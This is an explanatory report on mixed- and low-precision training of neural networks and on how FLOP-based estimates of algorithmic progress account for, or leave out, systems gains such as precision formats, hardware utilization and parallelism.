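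### Mixed precision

Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation. Some bits hold an exponent, which determines how large or small the number can be, and others hold the leading digits, which determine its precision. Until around 2017, researchers usually trained neural networks with 32-bit numbers. The 16-bit format FP16 takes half the space, but it rounds magnitudes below about 2^-24 to zero and cannot represent any above 65,504.

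Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, showed how to use FP16 for nearly all the arithmetic without losing accuracy. Their method has three parts:

- **Master weights.** The optimizer keeps a 32-bit copy of every parameter and applies its updates to that copy. Near 1, FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding an update of 0.0004 to a parameter of 1 gives 1 again. After a thousand such updates, the parameter should be 1.4 but would still be 1. When the researchers trained a Mandarin speech model without master weights, it lost 80% of its accuracy in relative terms.
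- **Loss scaling.** The software multiplies the loss by a constant before the backward pass. This multiplies every gradient by the same constant and lifts small ones out of the range that FP16 rounds to zero. The software divides the gradients by the constant before the update. One object detector failed to train without loss scaling, but matched its 32-bit accuracy with a factor of 8.
- **32-bit accumulation.** Each number in a matrix product is a sum of many smaller products. The chip multiplies in 16 bits but adds up the results in 32, which some of the models needed to match the 32-bit baseline.

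Six image classifiers trained in mixed precision, with the same settings as in 32-bit training, came within 0.3 percentage points of their 32-bit accuracy, and five of them scored slightly higher. Memory use fell by roughly half because activations took up most of it. The model state of a large language model doesn't shrink, though. Mixed precision with Adam takes 16 bytes per parameter, the same as storing a parameter, its gradient and two running averages in 32 bits.

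Many developers have since switched to another 16-bit format, bfloat16 (BF16). As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, BF16 has the same range as 32-bit numbers, so it doesn't need loss scaling, but it is less precise than FP16.

### Why the gain looks like faster chips

The FLOP count given by the 6ND rule doesn't depend on the number of bits. A model with 12 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP whether the chips multiply 32-bit numbers or 4-bit ones. But using fewer bits makes the multiplication faster. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by Nvidia, lists 4-bit matrix multiplication as four times as fast as BF16 on GB200 chips and six times as fast on GB300s. An analyst who tracks FLOP would see a cluster performing more operations per second and attribute the gain to hardware.

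Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, used a different measure of cost:

C = (6/16) × N × D × P,

where P is the number of bits. With 16 bits this is the usual 6ND, and with 4 bits it is a quarter of that. By this formula, the 12-billion-parameter run would cost 1.8 × 10^23 if all its arithmetic used 4 bits, and lower precision would count as a gain in efficiency instead of a gain in chip speed. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that real savings are smaller than the formula implies, because other parts of the system don't speed up as much.

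Precision also complicates utilization, since a chip has a different peak speed for each format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports an MFU of 86.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The run used 4-bit arithmetic, but Hu calculated MFU using the chip's BF16 peak. If the chip's 4-bit peak is four times as high, the run reached about 22% of that peak.

### What fewer bits do to the loss

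Unlike checkpointing, lower precision can affect what the model learns. Kumar and colleagues trained 465 small language models at various precisions and found that reducing the number of bits acted much like removing parameters. Their formula replaces N with an effective parameter count,

N_eff ≈ N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³,

where γ is a constant fitted to the results. The cube is there because parameters, activations and attention each lose some precision. With many bits, N_eff is almost equal to N, and as P shrinks it falls off faster and faster. Weighing this loss against the lower cost per operation, they estimated that 7 or 8 bits would be best. Going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large to reach the same loss.

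This law has not held up well at low precision. Kumar and colleagues fitted it using integer formats and models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, and they reduced precision only in the forward pass. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that its predictions were quite inaccurate for floating-point training with few bits. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, developed a 4-bit method that was competitive with 8-bit and 16-bit training once they took its speed into account.

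Tests on larger models are more informative. Before training DeepSeek-V3 mostly in 8 bits, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both 8 and 16 bits. The 8-bit loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit loss, which the company considered well within the random variation between runs.

Formats with 4 bits are much coarser. In Nvidia's NVFP4, a number can be only 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, and each group of 16 numbers is multiplied by a shared 8-bit scale factor. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* compared this format with 8-bit training over 10 trillion tokens. The gap in loss was under 1% for most of the run and rose to slightly above 1.5% at the end. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were nearly identical, at 62.58% with NVFP4 and 62.62% with 8-bit training. The average score on coding tests was 56.7% with NVFP4 and 59.5% with 8-bit training, a difference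 the paper suggests could be noise.

The gap may shrink as models grow. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap below 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and below 0.6% for one with 8 billion. The largest published example, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), is a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, which Nvidia trained in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens. A second full run in 16 bits would have been very expensive, so the developers branched off at three points, switched to BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses. The average gap was below 0.4%. The gap to a full 16-bit run could be somewhat larger, because a model trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits may not recover completely in such a short branch.

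*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026) did train full 16-bit counterparts, but used smaller models and only a trillion tokens.

| Model | Tokens | Formats compared | Loss gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion parameters | 1.33 trillion | 8-bit and 16-bit | under 0.25% | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| 230 billion parameters | about 0.9 trillion | 8-bit and 16-bit | under 0.25% | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
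| 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | 4-bit and 8-bit | slightly above 1.5% at the end | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.16 trillion | 4-bit and 16-bit | 2.11% | Hu |
| 8 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 4-bit and 16-bit | under 1.2% | Agrusa and colleagues |
| 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | 4-bit and 16-bit | under 0.81% | Agrusa and colleagues |
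| 550 billion parameters, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | 4-bit and 16-bit | under 0.4% on average, from short branches | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

These gaps matter more than their size suggests, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. In the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. Closing a 1% gap would then take about 22% more compute, since 1.01^20 ≈ 1.22, and closing a 0.4% gap would take about 8% more. By this rough conversion, 4-bit training has a compute-equivalent gain of between 0.8 and 0.95 when the gap is 1% or less. It can still reach a given loss in less time if the speedup outweighs the extra compute.

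The conversion may also overstate the harm. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia tried switching a 4-bit run to 8 bits after 19 trillion tokens. The loss improved, but accuracy on practical tasks did not, and Nvidia kept the 4-bit version.

### What comes from the chip and what from the software

The higher peak speed comes from the chip, which has circuits for multiplying numbers with fewer bits. But developers couldn't simply switch to the new formats. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that earlier methods of 8-bit training were not economically viable, and cites as evidence how much custom software DeepSeek had to write.

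Part of that software makes up for a weakness in the hardware. DeepSeek found that Nvidia's H800 chips kept only about 14 bits when adding up products of 8-bit numbers. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's code therefore moves the partial sums to the chip's general-purpose circuits after every 128 products and continues adding in 32 bits. It also gives each group of 128 activations its own scale factor, so one unusually large value doesn't reduce the precision of values in other groups. When the engineers used coarser groups for the gradients of activations, a 16-billion-parameter model diverged, meaning its training broke down.

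Training in 4 bits needs even more safeguards. Nvidia's method keeps the master weights, the optimizer values and about 15% of the layers in higher precision. It also rounds gradients up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, and applies a transformation that spreads out extreme values before some multiplications. Removing any one of these measures made the 12-billion-parameter model's loss worse. Agrusa and colleagues combined the best techniques from several methods, but their 8-billion-parameter model still diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits. They also found that the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. Finding a stable method therefore takes long, expensive experiments.

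Software also determines how much of the chip's speed a run can use. On one type of chip, Hu's model processed 18,800 tokens per second in BF16 and 27,600 with Nvidia's standard 4-bit software, about 1.5 times as many. With Hu's own software, which spends less time converting numbers between formats, it processed 37,900, or 2 times as many as in BF16. In *μnit Scaling*, Narayan, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained models in 8 bits up to 33% faster than in higher precision and with equal quality, although 8-bit multiplication is in theory twice as fast as 16-bit.

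Short formats can help even when the chip has no circuits for them. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* notes that 8-bit training also reduces memory use and communication, and puts the saving in activation memory for DeepSeek-V3 at about 16 GB per chip. In *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Nvidia chips that can't multiply 4-bit numbers. They stored activations and sent them between chips in 4 bits, then converted them to longer formats for the arithmetic. With a 671-billion-parameter model, this raised throughput by 12.5% over 8-bit training and cut peak activation memory by 14.8%. The chips were the same in both cases, so the whole gain came from software, but it would appear in FLOP-based accounts only as higher utilization.

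## What do the standard measures of algorithmic progress count and leave out?

Researchers have estimated algorithmic progress by retraining old and new models, by fitting statistical models to published results, and by removing innovations one at a time to see how much each contributes. All three approaches measure the resources used in FLOP, or in the parameters and tokens from which FLOP can be calculated. Systems advances can therefore affect the estimates only indirectly, or by accident.

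### Operations needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown took as their standard AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. They then worked out how much training newer designs needed to do as well, mostly by running public code themselves. For each design, they multiplied

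FLOP per image × images per epoch × number of epochs,

where an epoch is one pass through all the training images. AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion FLOP per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. The number of images was the same, so the gain was (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or about 44. Over seven years, the FLOP needed had halved roughly every 16 months.

The result depends on fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 epochs, and if its training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Lowering the newer networks' learning rates more smoothly during training often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

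The formula doesn't account for how fast the chips are, how many of them share the work, or how well the software uses them. Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that 44 might be too low, partly because it leaves out gains from lower precision, higher GPU utilization and better kernels (the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip). They also pointed to a contest in which the dollar cost of reaching a higher accuracy on ImageNet fell by a factor of 184, although they had found only a tenfold fall in FLOP for the same accuracy.

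Hernandez and Brown's practical reason for counting FLOP was that operations were usually the bottleneck in their own research. This reason was sound for image classifiers, which by 2020 fitted easily on one chip, but it no longer held for the largest language models. GPT-3, whose paper appeared the same month as theirs with Brown as first author, was too large for one chip.

But Hernandez and Brown also had a reason for counting FLOPs that still holds. They wanted to measure algorithmic improvement separately from faster chips and cheaper cloud services, and a FLOP count does that whatever the bottleneck is. It is no longer a good guide to how much a large run will cost, or whether anyone can carry it out. Hernandez and Brown recognized that the number of chips that can usefully share a run is a scientific question, but they grouped parallelization with spending in their account of effective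 compute.

### Estimates from published results

A measure based on one level of performance can depend heavily on which level is chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, and for 88% every 0.7 months. They therefore fitted a single statistical model to many published image classifiers, with accuracy depending on FLOP, the number of training images and the year. They estimated that the compute needed halved every nine months overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Between pairs of well-known networks, better algorithms explained 25% to 70% of the improvement.

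Erdil and Besiroglu argue that their method also captures "software-for-hardware" improvements that Hernandez and Brown may have missed. Their examples include DeepSpeed, the Microsoft library that contains ZeRO, and Nvidia's libraries of fast routines. If they are right, sharding is part of their measured total.

This is doubtful, because their input is still FLOP. One way they calculate FLOP is from the network's design and the number of images it processed in training. A faster library doesn't change the design, the number of images or the accuracy, so it can't affect the estimate.

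Their other way of calculating FLOP, however, can count better hardware utilization as algorithmic progress. It multiplies training time, number of chips, peak speed and utilization, and they often assumed a utilization of 30% when they had no better information. Suppose new software raises the real figure from 30% to 45%, so that the same run takes two-thirds as long. If the formula still uses 30%, the calculated compute falls by a third, and the network appears to be 1.5 times as efficient. The run does use fewer chip-hours, but the saving is counted as algorithmic progress only because the assumed utilization is wrong.

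Ho and colleagues adapted the approach to language models. They started from a scaling law,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and training tokens, as in the 6ND rule. E is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and A, B, α and β are constants. To represent progress, they replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)).

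Here Y is the model's publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress. If a newer model has a lower loss than an older one with the same N and D, the formula attributes the difference to the date. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate a + b and doubles every ln 2/(a + b) years.

They fitted variants of this formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. In their preferred version, which leaves out E because the data were too noisy to estimate it, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They extrapolated a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, but warned that nothing in their data directly showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also found that larger models and datasets explained 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance, and algorithms the remaining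 5% to 40%.

The paper's description of algorithmic progress is broader than its measure. Its introduction says algorithmic improvements include changes in "model architectures, optimization algorithms, and software frameworks". It also mentions FlashAttention, which computes attention in small blocks so that the chip moves less data to and from its main memory, with the same result as the ordinary method. But the fit uses only loss, parameters, tokens and date. Using FlashAttention to train a model would leave all four unchanged, provided the run finished at about the same time. The same is true of a better framework for sharding or parallelism.

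If the software lets developers train a larger model, the parameter count N goes up, and the formula counts all of the resulting improvement as scaling rather than algorithmic progress. With Ho and colleagues' fitted exponent of 0.068, the increase from 1.4 billion to 13 billion parameters that ZeRO allowed would shrink the parameter term of the loss by about 14%.

Systems work can raise their estimate in one indirect way. A language model predicts better when it can use more of the preceding text, but neither N nor D reflects how much it can use, so lower loss from longer contexts looks like progress over time. In a rough calculation, Ho and colleagues found that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts may have been 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. They think context lengths have grown substantially since FlashAttention, which made long contexts much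 more practical. Their estimate probably includes some of FlashAttention's benefit, but they can't say how much.

They estimate that the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over earlier designs is about 7, with an interval from 3 to 46, but note that this could similarly be too low if transformers also made it easier to use large amounts of compute productively.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines compute as including software and infrastructure as well as hardware, so a software framework that Ho and colleagues would call algorithmic could count as compute under that definition.

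### Removing innovations one at a time

A fitted trend doesn't identify the innovations behind it. Gundlach and colleagues looked for them with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions, position encodings, normalization, learning-rate schedules and optimizers on a small transformer. Most changes improved compute efficiency by a factor of less than 2. The product of the individual gains, including the switch to the transformer, was 21.7, but the changes together produced a gain of only 7.9.

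Even with rough figures from other research for mixture-of-experts models, tokenizers and better data, the total gain came to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to innovations whose benefits grow with compute. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, and found that the transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one.

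Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for typical notable models in 2023, they estimated these gains:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7 from a better balance between parameters and training data, which researchers at DeepMind worked out in 2022
- 2.6 from the other changes

The product is roughly 3,400, close to the reported total of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, the first two changes make up 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the total could be only about 20.

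These extrapolations are uncertain. The conference version of the study gives a total of 6,930, about twice the figure in the later revision. The LSTMs had at most 20.5 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that their training runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation spans a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute. The estimates also depend on the baseline. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, Gundlach and colleagues calculate progress of about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but none relative to ordinary transformers, because the gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

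Of these studies, theirs is the clearest about systems work. They write that FlashAttention saves time and energy without changing FLOP counts, and that pipeline and tensor parallelism make large-scale training more feasible. Their measure omits both, and they conclude that FLOP efficiency captures only part of algorithmic progress.

Their results also suggest that systems advances may matter more to measured progress than a compute-equivalent gain of 1 implies. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, developers had to train large models to get most of it, and they needed sharding and parallelism to do so. The measure assigns the whole gain to the transformer. But training large models also took bigger budgets and faster chips, so these experiments can't show how much of the gain is due to systems software.

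### The range of estimates and the role of data

In February 2026, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in a newsletter for Epoch AI. Ho prefers the term "software progress" because some measured gains may come from better data. Besides the 2024 study, the estimates for pretraining include *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many tests into one scale, and 2025 work by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

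| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, overall guess | 20 | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are 95% intervals, except for Scher's, which is an 80% interval. The range for Ho and colleagues is much wider than in their original paper because it comes from updated data. Ho's own guess, which includes training after the main run, is about 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

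One reason for the uncertainty is that developers often don't publish their training compute. Another is that the 2024 formula assumes every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill argues that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times lower.

A rate of 10 times a year would also be hard to explain by algorithms alone. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho thinks scale-dependent innovations explain some of this and better data explains much of the rest. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, makes a stronger version of this argument and objects to calling all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic progress".

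Some of the gain from data may come from how researchers count compute. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Researchers typically count only the small model's training and leave out the compute used for the larger model, which makes the small one look extremely efficient.

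Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of data directly. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a gain of 12 and newer recipes a gain of 3.7. The experiment was small and used ten fairly easy benchmarks, which may favor models trained on carefully filtered text.

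Patel and Han think work on models contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, and they give FlashAttention and other systems optimizations as examples. Their experiment can't test this, because the runs were small and they calculated compute as 6ND. A gain of 3.7 is therefore compatible with a much larger contribution from model and systems work.

### Estimates that include utilization

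Few estimates include utilization, and those that do are rough. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes offers one in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat, a small open project, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down like this:

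| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Optimizations for particular hardware and training setups | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The optimizations include parallelization, lower precision and FlashAttention. A factor of 2.5 would be about 14% of the total on a logarithmic scale. But Byrnes didn't measure the factors separately, calls the breakdown only plausible, and has no experience training language models. Nanochat also trains on a single machine with eight chips, so it is weak evidence about the techniques that let thousands of chips share a model.

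Byrnes also discusses a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithmic progress is about 4x a year. Amodei's estimate includes gains from running a model more efficiently on the hardware. He notes that the 2020 figure from Hernandez and Brown, equivalent to 1.68x a year, left these out. Amodei gives no calculation, and Byrnes suspects that some of the gains would also be counted as growth in compute.

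Estimates based on the price of using a finished model can also include better software. *The Price of Progress* (2025) takes the decline in what users pay for openly available models, adjusts for falling hardware prices, and attributes the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to algorithms. That figure would include software that lets a chip serve more users. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools a version of it, 3.22 times a year, with Ho and colleagues' estimate for training, and notes that the two roughly agree. Their agreement isn't evidence that systems gains are small, because both estimates have wide margins of error, and one measures the price of using models while the other measures the parameters and data needed to train them.

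## Where do systems gains appear in the accounts instead?

The 6ND rule calculates training compute from the model. The same total also follows from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilization.

For GPT-3, both calculations give about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Utilization here means MFU, since HFU would add recomputed operations to the total.

Systems advances leave 6ND alone for a given model, but each of them changes something on the right-hand side of this identity:

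- Sharding, tensor parallelism and pipeline parallelism raise the number of chips that can share a run, and also affect utilization.
- Activation checkpointing mainly affects utilization.
- Mixed precision raises the peak FLOP/s, on chips with circuits for the shorter format.

Where a systems gain appears depends on how the developer uses it. Suppose better software raises utilization from 32% to 40%. If the developer trains the same model, the run uses the same number of FLOP in four-fifths of the time, so the gain appears in neither compute figures nor measures of algorithmic progress. If the developer instead trains a larger model on the same chips for as long as before, the run uses 1.25 times as many FLOP, and the gain appears as growth in compute.

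The second case is probably the usual one. Amodei argues in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that more intelligent models are so valuable that companies put all their efficiency savings into training them and end up spending more.

Training compute for frontier models has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2018. Epoch AI has broken this growth down into three main factors: the number of chips, the computing power of each chip, and the length of the training run. Software has no separate category, so if sharding lets a developer train a model on 10,000 chips instead of 1,000, the increase is counted as growth in the number of chips.

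The number of chips has contributed the most to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* compares the first transformer, which Google's researchers trained on 8 chips for 12 hours in 2017, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took around 16,000 chips about two months. The number of chips grew 2,000-fold and the duration about 120-fold. Duration has little room left to grow. Runs rarely last longer than six months, because a developer who trains for longer risks finishing with outdated hardware and methods.

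### More money or better parallelism

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, or roughly tenfold a year, between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Between 1959 and 2012, compute had doubled only about every two years, in line with Moore's law. OpenAI attributed part of the faster growth to specialized chips, but most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

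OpenAI's history of the period shows how training methods limited the number of chips a run could use. From 2012 to 2014, few researchers had the infrastructure to train on many chips, and most used one to eight. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100, but data parallelism brought diminishing returns as chips were added. In 2016 and 2017, several developments raised the limit, including very large batches, faster connections between chips, and architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs.

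Most of these methods are not the techniques covered here. One of the architecture searches on OpenAI's list trained 12,800 networks on 800 chips, which takes a lot of hardware but doesn't require a large model. GPipe and ZeRO came later. Still, the analysis supports the more general point that the number of chips a run can use depends on research as well as budgets. OpenAI called some of these methods "algorithmic innovations" but counted their effect as compute.

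Two years later, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency up to 2018 to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They also split the 300,000 into two parts, Moore's law and a combined category for money and parallelization. A doubling every two years gives a factor of about 8 over six years, which leaves nearly 40,000 for the combined category, including any contribution from systems software.

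In a footnote, Hernandez and Brown explain why they kept money and parallelization together. In a fixed time, a researcher is limited both by how many chips are available, which is mainly a financial question, and by how many can work productively on the problem, which is a scientific one. Roughly,

chips used = the smaller of (chips the developer can afford, chips that can work together productively).

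Better parallelism raises the number of chips a run can use efficiently, so it leads to larger runs only if that number was below what the developer could afford. In the comparison by Narayanan and colleagues, for example, going from 768 to 1,536 chips under full sharding saved no time. A developer in that position gains nothing from a bigger budget but a lot from a better layout. The reverse is true for a university group that can afford eight chips. Both limits rose over the 2010s, and you can't tell from total compute alone how much each contributed.

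### Byrnes, Amodei and double counting

Systems work can also be invisible because it only offsets a loss. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes points out that it takes a great deal of engineering to keep utilization high as chips get faster and more of them share a run. If a company's utilization stayed the same for a year while its models grew, an outside observer would conclude that the company had bought more compute and made no algorithmic progress. Byrnes thinks the observer would miss a lot of innovation.

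The same work would appear to bring much larger gains if measured on a fixed cluster with a fixed training setup. Byrnes guesses that optimizations might make training 20 times as efficient as a crude first version, and three times as efficient as a version from many months later. But optimizations can't keep multiplying efficiency by ten every two years for any given setup, because utilization can't exceed 100% and a number can't have less than one bit.

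Byrnes uses this to criticize Amodei's estimate that algorithmic progress is now about 4x a year. In one of his examples, Anthropic trains at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. Communication problems in the larger cluster reduce utilization to 40%, and engineers rewrite the software to bring it back to 60%. Byrnes suspects that Amodei would count this as a 1.5-fold gain from algorithmic progress, although the growth in compute already includes it.

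The size of the error is easy to see if the purchase doubled the number of chips:

| Method of counting | Compute | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By FLOP actually performed | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| With the loss charged to the new chips | 2 × 40/60 = 1.33 | 60/40 = 1.5 | 2 |
| With the gain counted twice | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

The cluster performs twice as many useful operations per second as before, so the total must be 2. The first two rows are both consistent with this. The second credits the engineers with a factor of 1.5, which fairly describes how much their work raised output on the new cluster. But anyone who uses that number also has to say that the new chips alone would have raised output by only a third.

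In a second example, Anthropic switches to a chip that can multiply lower-precision numbers, and its staff work out how to train with them without losing much quality. This makes training 1.3 times cheaper. An outside analyst would attribute the saving to the chip's higher peak FLOP/s per dollar, so calling it algorithmic progress as well would again count it twice.

In Amodei's terms, a "compute multiplier" of 2 lets a developer reach a given score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. The saving can come from a better architecture or from running the model more efficiently on the hardware. Amodei notes that new generations of chips also lower the cost. Most multipliers are small, around 1.2, but occasionally one is about 10.

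This is a measure of cost, so it makes sense to multiply it by growth in spending. If a developer spends three times as much as last year and each dollar achieves four times as much, that is equivalent to twelve times last year's budget. Multiplying the same factor of four by growth in training FLOP counts some gains twice, because the growth in FLOP already reflects higher utilization, faster chips and lower precision.

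Amodei's own argument avoids the problem because it compares costs in dollars throughout, without a separate figure for compute growth. It concerns DeepSeek-V3, which was much cheaper to train than American models. Costs were falling about fourfold a year, and DeepSeek-V3 was about a factor of 2 behind the best American models of a year earlier, so Amodei reckons that a training cost one-eighth of theirs would have been on trend.

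Even under this definition, a company would overstate how far its costs had fallen if it multiplied together all the improvements its engineers had found but left out the losses from each expansion. In the 60–40–60 example, the repair alone gives a gain of 1.5, but the gain for the whole year is 1 because a useful operation costs the same at the end as at the start. It isn't clear whether Amodei's figure of 4 is overstated in this way.

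Byrnes offers an indirect argument that it does. He takes Amodei to be implying at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, which seems far too much for better learning algorithms plus optimizations with a ceiling. Some commenters replied that Amodei was only describing the current rate. The gain also seems to include cheaper computing, because Amodei introduces the guess of 4 by saying that an older estimate left out "efficiency and hardware". Dividing out the sixfold fall in hardware costs that Byrnes uses elsewhere in the same post would leave a gain of about 500-fold to explain. That is still a lot, but Amodei may also have been including better data.

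### Has utilization stayed flat?

Byrnes assumes that utilization has not changed much. The table below gives figures that a commenter on the post collected for several large runs, along with some from earlier sections. MegaScale is a training system from the Chinese company ByteDance. The fourth column shows which of the chip's peak speeds each percentage refers to.

| Year | Run or speed test | Chips | Precision of the peak | MFU |
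|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 10,000 V100s | 16-bit | about 20% |
| 2021 | Narayanan and colleagues (test) | 3,072 A100s | 16-bit | about 39% |
| 2022 | PaLM | 6,000 TPU v4s | not stated | 46% |
| 2022 | Korthikanti and colleagues (test) | 280 A100s | 16-bit | 56% |
| 2024 | MegaScale | 12,000 GPUs | not stated | 55% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 16,000 H100s | not stated | 38% to 43% |
| 2025 | Llama 4 | 32,000 H100s | 16-bit | 39% |

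GPT-3's utilization is much lower than the rest, and utilization shows no upward trend from 2021 on. Between GPT-3 and Llama 4, the number of chips grew 3.2-fold, the 16-bit peak of each chip about 8-fold, and utilization 2-fold. Together, these increases meant that the cluster performed about 50 times as many useful operations per second. If the comparison starts from the 2021 test instead, utilization contributes nothing to the increase.

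In a larger sample of 22 models, Epoch AI found that utilization rose slightly, by a factor of 1.1 a year (with a 90% confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.2). That would account for about 7% of the growth in training compute, but Epoch AI left it out of its main breakdown because it considered the sample too small and the trend too weak. So "flat" is a fair approximation, though a factor of 1.1 a year would still compound to 1.6 over five years.

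Utilization figures get harder to compare as number formats get shorter. The commenter describes Llama 4's 39% as a 16-bit equivalent. If most of that run's arithmetic was in 8 bits, where the chips' peak is twice as high, it used about 20% of what they could do. The gap is wider for Hu's 4-bit run from 2026, which reached either 86.3% or about 22%, depending on which format's peak is the baseline.

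Flat utilization also doesn't prove that engineers were making up for losses, since larger clusters may never have caused much loss. To find out, one would have to measure utilization as a cluster grows and the software stays the same.

Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, ran this kind of experiment at Meta. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with fully sharded data parallelism on up to 2,048 H100 chips, keeping the amount of work per chip constant. Up to 128 chips, communication could mostly take place during computation. Beyond that it couldn't, because collecting and distributing parameters takes longer as more chips take part, while the computation on each chip stays the same. Between 128 and 2,048 chips, the throughput of each chip fell by 37%, but its power consumption fell by only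 6%.

Most of the loss was avoidable. At 2,048 chips, adding tensor parallelism raised throughput by 53%. The model already fit in memory without it, but it helped because splitting each layer among a few chips leaves fewer separate groups to exchange parameters. If the two results share a baseline, each chip first fell to 63% of its earlier speed and then recovered to about 96%. This closely matches Byrnes's imaginary example, and an outside observer would have seen only a sixteenfold increase in compute.

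Choosing a better layout doesn't recover every loss in utilization. The team kept the total batch at 32 texts and used the best layout they could find for each number of chips. Going from 16 chips to 256 still cut utilization from 40% to less than 15%, so 16 times as many chips did less than 6 times as much work.

Faster chips, like larger clusters, tend to lower utilization. With the best layout for each chip, utilization was 59.7% on A100s and 40.8% on H100s, because peak 16-bit speed had risen 3.2 times while connections within a server and access to memory were only 50% faster. An H100 therefore did about 2.2 times as much useful work as an A100, measured as utilization multiplied by peak speed. If reported utilization stayed near 40% or above across this change of chips, as the table suggests, software probably had to improve to keep it there.

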